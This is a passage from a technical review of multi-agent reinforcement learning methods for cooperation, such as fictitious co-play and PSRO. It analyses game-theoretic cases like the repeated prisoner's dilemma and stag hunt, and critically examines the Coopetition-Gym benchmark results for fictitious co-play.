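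The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. The Delft agent had no memory of earlier steps, and the program saved checkpoints at fixed times instead of choosing them by reward. Ordonez also suggests that the self-play partners may have been too alike. The result is weak evidence against the original finding, but it shows that a pool of checkpoints does not guarantee a large gain on a small budget.

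### Fictitious co-play as a baseline

More recent work uses FCP mainly as a baseline. One limitation is that FCP agents practised with many partners but, in most later comparisons, in only one kitchen at a time. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent by self-play, with no partner pool, in kitchens that a program generated at random from about 10¹⁷ possibilities. They kept the five standard kitchens out of training and gave every method three billion training steps.

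When Jha and colleagues paired agents from independent runs of the same method, their cross-environment agents outscored FCP in the five standard kitchens, even though only the FCP agents had trained there. This challenges the idea that an agent needs varied partners to cooperate with strangers. FCP also scored zero in 100 new kitchens, which is unsurprising for an agent that has seen only one kitchen. The researchers suggest that constantly changing the kitchen stops an agent from relying on a fixed sequence of moves and pushes it towards general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way.

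A study with 80 people in the ring and circuit kitchens supported this explanation. The cross-environment agents outscored FCP, collided with people least often and received the best ratings. The highest score, however, went to E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains a network to predict them.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (November 2026) combined the two ideas in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained self-play partners across many generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late checkpoints as in FCP, and trained a new agent with this pool in varied kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. Performance dropped clearly when the researchers removed this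 task.

The combined method beat FCP, the maximum-entropy method and cross-environment self-play, both when paired with other agents and in a study with 73 people. The researchers did not compare it with E3T. The combined method's advantage does not seem to come from a more varied pool. Its pool scored 0.30 and FCP's scored 0.31 on a measure of how much partners' choices differ in the same situation, averaged over the five standard kitchens. The pool for CoMeDi, a method that rewards each new partner for being incompatible with the existing ones, scored 0.43, yet CoMeDi's final agent did worse. Partner variety helps, but a more varied pool does not guarantee a better agent.

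PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues released in October 2026, instead uses a language model to create the partners. The model writes descriptions of different ways to play, such as a cook who only loads the pots, and turns each into a program. A second model checks recordings of the program in play against the description, and the first model revises the program if they don't match. The researchers trained agents with these partners in four shared-reward games and tested them with four new hand-written partners per game. The table gives average team rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

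| Game | FCP | Self-play pool without early checkpoints | Maximum-entropy population | CoMeDi | PopGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| Collecting food together | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Hunting rabbits or stags | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| *Overcooked* | 40.5 | 63.4 | 33.8 | 86.3 | 120.9 |

PopGen had the highest average in every game, although its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game and *Overcooked* was within the variation between runs. FCP scored zero with its worst partner in both of those games.

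These results show the weakness of a small FCP pool more than a weakness of the method at its original scale. Each FCP pool came from only four self-play runs, compared with 32 in the original study. In the landmark game, the runs in a pool settled on an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks. Four runs that each chose a landmark at random would cover about 2.7, so the gaps are about what chance would produce, and 32 such runs would almost certainly cover all four. More runs might not have fixed the *Overcooked* pools, which had too many partners that fetched onions. In all 20 self-play runs examined, serving soup made up 0% of the partners' recorded task actions, after rounding. The pools evidently lacked the fully trained experts that FCP is supposed to include. PopGen's partners are programs that need no such training, which helps when computing resources are limited. The researchers have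 not yet tested PopGen with people.

### Two teams

In some games, teammates share a reward while the teams play a zero-sum game against each other. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls these "mixed cooperative-competitive games". Any two players in them have either identical or directly opposed interests, so they differ from coopetitive games despite the similar name.

Self-play can fail here even though teammates want the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors, and one of each makes paper. (The paper's statement of the rules swaps scissors and paper, but its analysis requires this version.) Suppose all four players choose 1, so both teams play scissors and tie. If one player switches to 0, their team plays paper and loses. No player gains by switching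 alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if both teammates switched, they would play rock and win.

Xu and colleagues call the first situation a local equilibrium. In a global equilibrium, no team can gain even if its members change their policies together. Here, each team must play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Teammates cannot do this by choosing independently. If each picks 0 with probability *p*, rock and scissors are equally likely only when *p* is a half, and then paper comes up half the time. They have to coordinate their choices, for instance by drawing a joint plan at random before each game.

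In the experiment, self-play and fictitious self-play both settled on scissors and stayed there. The researchers also proved a more general result, using a game in which a team does best if all its members choose 0 but loses a point if one player switches from 1 to 0 alone. For a broad class of self-play algorithms, including fictitious self-play, the probability that randomly initialised agents miss the global equilibrium approaches 1 exponentially fast as the teams grow.

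The researchers proved that training against a frozen opponent lets a team reach the better outcome from more starting points than self-play does. PSRO benefits from this, but only if it trains each new policy from scratch. When the researchers started each policy from the previous one to save time, PSRO got stuck on scissors too. Fictitious cross-play therefore trains two sets of policies. The main policy plays against itself, its past versions and a set of counter-policies. Each counter-policy starts from scratch or from an early checkpoint and learns to beat frozen versions of the main policy. If a counter-policy learns to play rock, the main policy has to stop playing scissors.

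Fictitious cross-play also worked in larger games. In a three-against-three battle, self-play agents stayed at the edge of the map, because an agent that advanced alone would face three enemies. Fictitious cross-play agents learned to wait and attack together. Their estimated exploitability was 10.6, compared with 28.7 for self-play and 21.2 for fictitious self-play. In simulated eleven-a-side football, fictitious cross-play agents won more than 94% of their matches against the two opponents available for direct play.

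Fictitious cross-play corrects a coordination failure within a team, not a collapse to defection. The two players on the scissors team receive the same reward, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither gains at the other's expense. They can escape the failure by choosing their actions jointly to maximise that reward. A collapse to defection between the teams is also impossible by definition, because their contest is zero-sum.

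## Why can a best response to past partners be defection?

Players with separate rewards may be unable to escape a bad equilibrium the way teammates with a shared reward can, because each player can gain by abandoning the joint plan. In some games, an agent trained as a best response to past partners therefore learns to defect no matter who those partners were, while in others it does so only if it trained with certain kinds of partners.

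### A single round

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection then earns 1 + *p* more than cooperation against a partner who cooperates with probability *p*. A player using fictitious play takes *p* to be the fraction of past rounds in which the other player cooperated. Since 1 + *p* is positive for every possible history, the player defects from its first best response onwards.

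Best response determines every move except the first. Even if both players cooperate in the first round, both defect from the second round on. After *t* rounds their average rate of cooperation is 1/*t*, which falls towards zero. Averaging over past play, which helps in rock-paper-scissors, makes no difference here.

The same calculation applies to a pool of saved partners if *p* is the pool's average rate of cooperation. Fictitious co-play, population play and PSRO all train an agent against some mix of partners, and in the prisoner's dilemma the best response to every mix is to defect. A more cooperative pool only makes defection more attractive. Lanctot and colleagues observe that fictitious play, which does not take into account how its saved policies perform, can end up "repeatedly generating the same best responses", which in this game fills the pool with defectors.

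This argument assumes that each agent maximises its own return. If agents maximised the pair's total instead, cooperation would be dominant, because cooperating would earn the pair 6 points rather than 5 when the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 when the partner defects.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

PSRO lets the designer choose the solver that weights the saved policies, so a designer might try to avoid defection by choosing a more cooperative solver. The most permissive standard solver looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. As in a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan from publicly known probabilities and privately tells each player its part. But in the coarse version, each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the instruction, and no player gains by opting out and committing to one fixed action.

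Let σ(a) be the probability of joint plan a, and let Gᵢ(a) be player i's payoff from it. The condition is that, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

Σ σ(a) × [Gᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − Gᵢ(a)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all joint plans and a₋ᵢ is the other players' part of the plan. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, and so does every correlated equilibrium.

Even so, the prisoner's dilemma has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose the mediator chooses mutual cooperation with probability *x*, row alone cooperating with probability *y*, and column alone cooperating with probability *z*. A row player who opts out and always defects gains 2 points when the plan was mutual cooperation, 1 when row alone was to cooperate, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, opting out cannot raise either player's expected payoff, so 2*x* + *y* ≤ 0 for the row player and 2*x* + *z* ≤ 0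 for the column player. Probabilities cannot be negative, so *x*, *y* and *z* are all zero, and the mediator always recommends mutual defection.

*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves that if a game with a very large population has a strictly dominant strategy, its only coarse correlated equilibrium always recommends that strategy. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) uses the recommendation of dominant actions as one of the conditions that single out coarse correlated equilibrium from other solution concepts.

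The result requires an action that beats every alternative. Without one, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is always worse than some particular alternative. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives an example in which the row player has three actions and plays a dominated one 25% of the time in equilibrium. This cannot happen in a game with two actions, like the prisoner's dilemma, because if one action is dominated, the other is dominant.

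### What population learning guarantees about welfare

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* introduced joint PSRO (JPSRO), a version of PSRO in which the solver assigns probabilities to combinations of the players' saved policies. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made this practical for larger games. Training a separate network for every policy takes a lot of compute, so they used one network that takes a short vector as an extra input, with a different vector for each policy. While the network learns a new policy, it is also trained to keep the old ones unchanged.

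Liu and colleagues proved that their method converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium if the solver computes one and the network copies new policies and preserves old ones exactly. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. They list as a limitation that the theorem does not establish which equilibrium the players will reach or how much they will earn there.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that the limitation matters. Two of the six small games they solved exactly were not zero-sum: a negotiation between a smuggler and a sheriff, and a trading game with a shared reward. In both, their method and JPSRO approached an equilibrium, but the players' total return did not converge to the highest total an equilibrium could give. The 2021 experiments had reached that total in both games. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to tie-breaking. The earlier software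 always picked the first of several equally good actions, which happened to help the players coordinate, while the newer experiments spread the choice evenly among them.

A designer can instead set the solver to pick the equilibrium with the highest total return, as the 2021 paper proposed. This changes nothing in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. In games with several equilibria, the solver can choose only among combinations of policies that training has already produced.

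### The stag hunt

A best response can be uncooperative even when no action is dominant. In a stag hunt slightly simpler than the earlier one, stag is worth 4 if both players hunt it and 0 otherwise, and hare is always worth 3. A player who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is a best response only if *p* is at least 3/4.

Under fictitious play, the outcome depends on the early moves. If both players open with the same move, stag or hare, they repeat it forever. If one opens with stag and the other with hare, each responds to the other's first move, so they swap moves in the second round. Each has then seen the other hunt stag half the time, which is too little to make stag the best response, so both hunt hare from then on.

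A long record makes a poor start hard to correct, because fictitious play gives old rounds the same weight as new ones. Suppose a player has watched a partner play randomly for 20 rounds and hunt stag in 10 of them. The partner would then have to hunt stag 20 times in a row to raise its stag rate to 30 out of 40, or 3/4. The partner would earn nothing in those rounds, since the player would still be hunting hare.

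Early checkpoints create a similar problem for FCP. Suppose all the self-play runs somehow learned to hunt stag every time. A third of the pool is final checkpoints, which always hunt stag, and another third is untrained agents, which do so about half the time. For the pool's average to reach 3/4, the half-trained partners must hunt stag at least 75% of the time. But FCP chooses the half-trained checkpoint by looking for half of the final reward, which is 2 here. Random play already earns 2.5, so this rule would pick another nearly random agent. The pool would then hunt stag only about two-thirds of the time, and the best response in a single round would be to hunt hare.

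Strouse and colleagues found that clumsy partners were valuable in *Overcooked*, where a skilled agent can make up for a partner's mistakes, but a player in this stag hunt has no way to compensate for a partner who doesn't join the hunt.

### A pool for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, a partner can reward cooperation in later rounds, so whether cooperating earns more than defecting depends on how many partners do this. In one example, a game lasts 100 rounds and a share *q* of the partners in the pool play tit-for-tat. Half of the rest always defect, and the other half toss a coin to choose their move in every round.

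The table compares four policies. "Grim trigger" cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

| Agent's policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | Against a coin-flipper | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 0 | 150 | 75 + 225*q* |
| Always defect | 104 | 100 | 300 | 200 − 96*q* |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 | 224.25 | 161.625 + 138.375*q* |
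| Grim trigger | 300 | 99 | 297 | 198 + 102*q* |

A constant defector earns 5 points from tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Against a coin-flipper, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3. Tit-for-tat cooperates with the coin-flipper in the first round and then copies its previous move, so it earns an average of 1.5 + 99 × 2.25 = 224.25. Grim trigger cooperates with the coin-flipper for two rounds on average before it sees a defection, and then it always defects. It earns 1.5 points less in each of those two rounds than it would by defecting, so its average total is 300 − 3 = 297.

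The averages in the last column give each policy's break-even point against constant defection.

- **Always cooperate:** 75 + 225*q* > 200 − 96*q*, so 321*q* > 125 and *q* must exceed about 0.39.
- **Tit-for-tat:** 161.625 + 138.375*q* > 200 − 96*q*, so 234.375*q* > 38.375 and *q* must exceed about 0.16.
- **Grim trigger:** 198 + 102*q* > 200 − 96*q*, so 198*q* > 2 and *q* must exceed about 0.01.

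An unconditional cooperator gives points away to everyone, so it needs many reciprocating partners to make up the loss. Tit-for-tat loses only one point to a constant defector, but it keeps cooperating about half the time with coin-flippers, which are no more likely to cooperate in return. Grim trigger soon stops cooperating with both.

An agent that remembers the whole episode can do better still. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation whatever the agent does, so the agent can defect in the first round and still learn from its partner's move. If the partner defected, it is not playing tit-for-tat, and the agent keeps defecting. If the partner cooperated, the agent starts cooperating and stops as soon as the partner does something that tit-for-tat would not. This policy earns 299 with tit-for-tat, 100 with a constant defector and 298.5 with a coin-flipper, and it beats constant defection once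 *q* exceeds 0.4%. In principle, very few reciprocating partners are enough to make some cooperation worthwhile.

However, training may not find such a policy. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) studied learners that improve by small steps in a repeated game where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. They define a partner's reciprocity *r* as how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after the learner defects. Reciprocity is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for constant defectors and coin-flippers. Each extra unit of cooperation loses the learner *c* and returns *br*, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*.

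Against a mixed pool, these gains and losses add up. Suppose an agent always defects against the pool above, with *b* = 2*c*. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, becoming slightly more willing to cooperate after a defection raises its payoff only if tit-for-tat players make up more than 43% of the pool. The payoffs differ a little from those in the table, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between 0.4% and 43%. An agent can therefore be stuck at constant defection even though a very different policy would give it a higher payoff.

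### Cooperative partners are not enough

The share *q* counts partners who reward cooperation, which excludes those who cooperate no matter what the other player does. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection earns 500 over 100 rounds and constant cooperation earns 300. An agent trained only with such partners would learn to defect.

More generally, if no partner reacts to what the agent does, the agent faces 100 separate single-round games, and the best response is to defect in all of them.

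This can trap a method that builds its pool from best responses. Suppose that JPSRO starts with a coin-flipping policy for each player. The best response is constant defection, which joins the pool. The payoff table now has two policies:

| | Coin-flipper | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin-flipper** | 225, 225 | 50, 300 |
| **Always defect** | 300, 50 | 100, 100 |

This table is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Constant defection is dominant, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium puts all the weight on it. No policy can earn more than 100 against a constant defector, so the algorithm stops. It has correctly found an equilibrium of the 100-round game, although two tit-for-tat players would earn 300 each.

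Equal weights, as in fictitious play, don't help either. Neither policy in the pool responds to its partner's actions, so the best response is constant defection again, in this round and every later one. With exact best responses, this process never adds a conditional cooperator to the pool.

### What freezing a partner changes

An agent can influence its partner in two ways. Within an episode, the partner may react to the agent's moves. Between episodes, a partner that is still learning may change its policy based on what happened in earlier episodes. Freezing the partner's policy removes only the second kind of influence.

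Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, wrote this second influence as a formula. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that define the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary, or "naive", learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A learning-aware agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇V₂.

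Here ∇V₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ raises the partner's return fastest, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. The agent can affect Δθ₂ because V₂ also depends on θ₁. A frozen partner has η = 0, so Δθ₂ is zero whatever the agent does. Cooperating with a frozen defector loses the agent one point a round in every episode and never teaches the defector to cooperate.

The same sacrifice can be worthwhile when the partner is still learning. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) paired a selfish learner with one that tried to raise the pair's total return when their earnings were similar and to make the split fairer when they were not. Starting from mutual defection, these pairs reliably reached cooperation, whereas two selfish learners never did. The second learner adopted a policy that made cooperation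 the selfish learner's best response, and the selfish learner adjusted to it, which a frozen partner could not have done.

A frozen tit-for-tat player still rewards cooperation, however, because its policy is to copy the agent's last move. Its stability can even be an advantage. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studied agents that infer whether a partner is hostile when moves sometimes go wrong by accident. When two such agents play together, one may mistake an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other correctly infers that the retaliation was deliberate and retaliates in turn, and cooperation collapses. Tit-for-tat has no beliefs to revise, so retaliating against it does not set off this spiral.

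An ordinary learner also loses little when its partners are frozen, because its update rule already treats them as fixed. Whether FCP's frozen pool supports cooperation therefore depends mainly on the policies that self-play produced before freezing.

### What self-play tends to produce

Naive learners usually learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues gave two learners policies with five adjustable numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Both learners could therefore play tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 a round, and mutual defection gave each −2. Over 50 training runs, naive learners averaged −1.98, while learning-aware agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat.

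McAvoy and colleagues found a similar result with a different learning rule. Their selfish learners tried small random changes to their policies and kept those that raised their own return. In the game they played, cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. About 6% of runs from 100,000 random pairs of starting policies ended in mutual cooperation, and the vast majority ended in mutual defection.

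Both experiments paired separate learners, and self-play between identical copies can turn out differently. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies an agent that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action after each possible previous round. The agent starts out always defecting, but its table overestimates the value of cooperating. As it plays against its copy, the estimated value of defecting falls until cooperation looks better. Both players use the same table, so they switch together, and each player's first attempt to cooperate is met with cooperation.

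The agent eventually learns a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Bertrand and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability if the initial values are suitably optimistic and the agent learns in small steps and explores little. They observed the same result with neural networks. Self-play can therefore end in cooperation, although the proof relies on the two players being exact copies.

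The result also depends on the payoffs. Pavlov is a stable outcome only if γ, the weight that the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one, is greater than

(5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1

with the payoffs used here. But γ is always below 1, so the theorem does not cover this version of the game. Pavlov partners would be of little use in the pool anyway. Against one, a constant defector earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, or 300 over 100 rounds, exactly what a constant cooperator earns. Two agents can thus cooperate perfectly in self-play and still give a newcomer no reason to do so.

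The outcome can also change when many learners train together. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each adjusting its policy to the whole population. The learners ended up always defecting if they all learned at the same speed, but if their speeds varied widely, they settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. Slow learners held on to the reciprocity they had started with while the others became less forgiving, and this eventually made cooperation worthwhile again. Adding a little random noise to each update also led the population to cooperate, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. The first stage of FCP resembles the isolated pair more closely, since it trains each run separately.

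### The consequences for fictitious co-play

Suppose all 32 self-play runs in stage one end in constant defection. The final checkpoints, a third of the pool, are defectors. The half-trained checkpoints are probably defectors too, because reward falls during such a run and FCP's rule picks a late checkpoint. The untrained agents cooperate or defect with roughly equal probability. No partner rewards cooperation, so *q* is zero. Against this pool, constant defection earns about 167 points, tit-for-tat about 141 and constant cooperation 50.

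Training with more seeds does not help if every run ends the same way, because 3,200 runs would give the same proportions of partner types as 32. Saving more checkpoints only adds stages between random play and defection, which would raise *q* only if the agents became conditional cooperators at some point during training.

The untrained partners don't add the right kind of variety, because they move at random and ignore what their partner does. An agent that follows a randomly chosen rule, such as "cooperate 80% of the time after mutual cooperation and 10% after mutual defection", may respond to its partner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation when they added these rule-following agents to the training pool, and mutual defection when they did not.

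The prospects are less clear if a few runs succeed. Suppose that 6% of them produce tit-for-tat, in line with McAvoy and colleagues' rate of mutual cooperation, and that both trained checkpoints from those runs play it. The pool then has a *q* of about 4%. Constant defection still earns more than tit-for-tat or constant cooperation, but grim trigger earns about 6 points more than constant defection, a gain of just under 4%. An agent with memory could earn that extra reward, but it would have to discover a policy that helps with only one partner in 25. With 32 runs, there is a 14% chance that none succeeds. More runs would lower that chance but wouldn't raise the expected share of tit-for-tat partners.

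Because defection is dominant in the single-round game, it is FCP's best response there, whatever partners self-play produces. For the repeated game, the break-even points are exact, but they show only what would follow from a given pool. Predicting that FCP will collapse there requires evidence that self-play yields no partners who reward cooperation, or that the final agent fails to learn how to benefit from the few it meets.

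## What did the Coopetition-Gym experiments find?

Pant and Yu, of the University of Toronto, tested FCP in Coopetition-Gym, their free software benchmark of twenty coopetitive games, and published two conflicting accounts of the results. According to a short summary in the benchmark's documentation, FCP fails catastrophically. In a much longer study from May 2026, FCP ranks between 4th and 11th out of 18 methods, depending on the type of game.

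### The benchmark

In every game, each player has an endowment and decides at each step how much of it to invest in a joint project. The amount invested is the player's level of cooperation, so an action is a number on a continuous scale rather than a choice between cooperating and defecting. Players can compete only by investing less, not by other means such as cutting prices or sabotaging a rival. The rules of each game determine what each player receives. Games have two to six players and last 40 to 200 steps.

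Pant and Yu divide the games into four groups of five.

| Group | What the games model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Players depend on each other to a fixed degree | A supplier has bought special equipment for one buyer, who can now squeeze it |
| Trust | Each player's trust in the others rises and falls with their behaviour | Two partners try to rebuild trust after a crisis |
| Collective action | A team shares what it produces, so members can free-ride, but sustained effort earns a loyalty bonus | Volunteers maintain open-source software |
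| Reciprocity | Players respond to what others did in recent steps | Six players share a resource, with penalties that grow for repeat offenders |

Four of the games imitate real partnerships: the Samsung–Sony venture that made LCD panels, the Renault–Nissan alliance, the Apache web server project and Apple's App Store. Pant and Yu scored each simulation against the historical record on a checklist of 55 or 60 items, and the scores ranged from 82% to 98%. These scores support their choice of parameters for those four games, but they do not show how well any learning algorithm performs.

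In the benchmark's standard setting, agents do not learn from their own payoffs alone. If πᵢ is player i's payoff, the agent's reward is

πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼπⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other players and Dᵢⱼ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much player i depends on player j. Sony relied heavily on Samsung's factories, so Sony's reward includes 86% of Samsung's payoff, while Samsung's includes only 64% of Sony's. Some games add terms for trust, loyalty or reciprocity. Pant and Yu also tried two other reward settings, but the rankings below all come from this one.

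### One round of TrustDilemma

TrustDilemma is a two-player game that Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0* page describes as a continuous version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player has 100 units per round. If the players invest a₁ and a₂, and split the value of working together equally, the documentation's default formula gives player 1 a payoff of

(100 − a₁) + 20 ln(1 + a₁) + ½ × 0.65 × √(a₁a₂).

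The first term is what the player keeps, the second is what the investment produces by itself, and the third is the player's half of the joint value. The joint value is zero if either player invests nothing. The table shows some outcomes before trust has any effect.

| Investments | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 23 and 23 | 148.0 | 148.0 |
| 50 and 50 | 144.9 | 144.9 |
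| 50 and 25 | 140.1 | 151.7 |
| 100 and 100 | 124.8 | 124.8 |

If both players invest 50, either can gain about 7 points by cutting back to 25, and the other loses about 5. This only partly resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because two players who both invest 50 would earn more if both invested less. In the single-round equilibrium, each invests about 23. The total is largest when each invests about 29, which pays only 148.5. Pant and Yu write that full cooperation beats the equilibrium by a wide margin in their games, but under this formula two players who invest everything earn much less than at the equilibrium.

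Trust is what can make larger investments worthwhile. After each round, the program compares a player's investment with a baseline, which depends on the endowment and earlier actions. Let T be the partner's trust in that player, between 0 and 1, and let s be a signal between −1 and 1 that is positive if the player invested more than the baseline. Trust then changes as follows:

- if s is positive, T rises by 0.10 × s × (1 − T);
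- if s is negative, T falls by 0.30 × |s| × T.

The signal is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between the investment and the baseline, and it exceeds 0.9 when the difference is 1.5 units. So on a scale of 0 to 100, almost any shortfall counts as full defection and almost any surplus as full cooperation.

Suppose the baseline is 35. Coopetition-Gym's *Quick Start Tutorial* labels any investment below this level as defection. Both players start with a trust of 0.5, then player 1 invests 50 and player 2 invests 25. Player 2's trust in player 1 rises to 0.55, while player 1's trust in player 2 falls to 0.35. The loss is three times the gain, but only at a trust of 0.5. At 0.8, a defection reduces trust by 0.24 and a cooperative move adds only 0.02, and it takes eight cooperative rounds to restore the trust lost in one defection.

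The equilibrium investment of 23 would count as defection here. A player who chooses it does well in the current round but reduces the partner's trust, which affects later payoffs. According to Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference*, an episode lasts 100 steps unless trust collapses first. If a player always invests less than the baseline, trust that starts at 0.5 drops below 0.05 in seven rounds.

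A low total return may reflect episodes that ended early more than poor choices in each round. Without trust, two players who always invest the same amount earn at least 100 each per round, about two-thirds of the maximum. If a method scores far below that in TrustDilemma, the loss must come mostly through trust, and when an episode stops after 20 rounds, the players miss the payoffs from the other 80.

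### The early summary

Pant and Yu published their first results as a list of highlights in the Coopetition-Gym documentation. They evaluated 20 algorithms in the interdependence and trust games, running 760 experiments with 76,000 evaluation episodes in total. They wrote that self-play and FCP "fail catastrophically" and that a policy of always investing 50% of the endowment outperformed every learning algorithm.

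The list contains no returns for any algorithm. It refers readers for details to Coopetition-Gym's *Benchmark Results* page, where Pant and Yu say only that comprehensive results are forthcoming. The figures behind the early summary do not appear to be public, so readers cannot tell whether "catastrophically" means low cooperation, miscoordination, numerical divergence or a failure to learn the game, or even whether FCP did worse than random play.

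Pant and Yu test constant policies by having every player invest the same fixed share, so no player can exploit another. The success of the 50% policy in this test shows that the learners missed a better joint outcome. A single agent that always invested 50% might still do badly, because its partners could take advantage of it.

Pant and Yu also report a correlation of 0.55 between trust and return, and conclude that trust "causally drives performance". At that correlation, trust statistically accounts for about 30% of the variation in returns. The games' rules make payoffs depend on trust, but the correlation cannot measure how strong that effect is, because larger investments can raise both trust and return.

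### The 2026 rankings

The May 2026 study covers all twenty games and 16 trained algorithms. Pant and Yu ran each algorithm with seven random seeds and later added three more. They also tested random play and a version of tit-for-tat that matches the partner's previous investment, bringing the total to 18 methods.

The table gives average returns in thousands for each group of games, with dashes for missing figures. The self-play agent here uses PPO, the policy gradient method that did well in the zero-sum experiments. The best learners were ISAC, in which each agent learns separately and receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and COMA, which uses information about all the players during training.

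| Method | Interdependence | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 46 | 41 | 751 | 97 |
| FCP's rank out of 18 | 8th | 11th | 4th | 7th |
| Self-play PPO | 14 | 18 | – | 29 |
| Random play | 18 | 32 | 57 | 43 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33 | 45 | 611 | 110 |
| Best learner | 70 (COMA) | 65 (ISAC) | 1,272 (ISAC) | 126 (COMA) |
| Equilibrium reference | 23 | 62 | 79 | – |

The equilibrium reference is the return of policies that Pant and Yu computed from the games' rules rather than by training. For the first two groups, they used one type of equilibrium policy in four games and another in the fifth, so the figures here are averages weighted by the number of games. For collective action, the reference is the equilibrium in which everyone free-rides. In the interdependence group, one algorithm averaged slightly more than COMA, but it ran in only two of the five games.

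FCP scored well above random play in three of the groups. On a scale where random play is 0% and the best learner is 100%, it reached 55% in the interdependence games, 57% in collective action and 65% in reciprocity. It did worst in the trust games, where it reached only 25%. It scored below tit-for-tat in both the trust and reciprocity games. These results are mediocre for a trained agent but hardly catastrophic.

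Self-play PPO scored below random play in the interdependence, trust and reciprocity games. In the interdependence games, it averaged 13,674, compared with 17,595 for random play. These low returns alone do not prove that it had learned to defect.

The results do not fit the explanation in Pant and Yu's early summary, which links the failure of both methods to the fact that Nash equilibria can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. If this fully explained the failure, both methods should earn roughly as much as the equilibrium policies. In the interdependence games, FCP earned twice as much as the equilibrium reference, and self-play PPO earned about 40% less than the reference. In the trust games, the reference earned much more than either method. Neither method appears to have settled on the equilibrium that Pant and Yu computed, though a game may have others.

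### What the FCP score measures

Pant and Yu describe their version of FCP in one sentence, saying that it builds a population of checkpoints and trains against members drawn from it. They do not mention the original method's two stages or its frozen pool of partners from independent self-play runs. If the Coopetition-Gym agent instead trains with its own earlier versions, all its partners come from a single run, and the method is closer to fictitious self-play.

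Pant and Yu trained self-play PPO with a standard software library, Stable-Baselines3, and FCP with their own code. Because the two methods differ in their code as well as their partners, the large gap between their scores doesn't isolate the benefit of a partner pool.

The test may not suit FCP either. After training, Pant and Yu ran 100 evaluation episodes with random exploration switched off. They do not describe testing agents with unfamiliar partners, which FCP is meant to prepare them for. If the agents played with copies of themselves or with others from the same run, the ranking measures how well a group trained by each method does together. A good FCP agent could rank low on that test because it does not train with copies of itself.

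The rankings also don't measure how much FCP agents cooperated. Pant and Yu report that ISAC agents invested 35% to 45% of the maximum in the collective-action games, but they give no such figure for FCP. As part of a separate audit of when a player can gain by exploiting its partners, they tested what happens when one player halves its investment while the others keep theirs the same. The audit used fixed actions instead of the trained policies, so the results were identical for every algorithm. They describe the games and can't show how an FCP agent responds to a defector.

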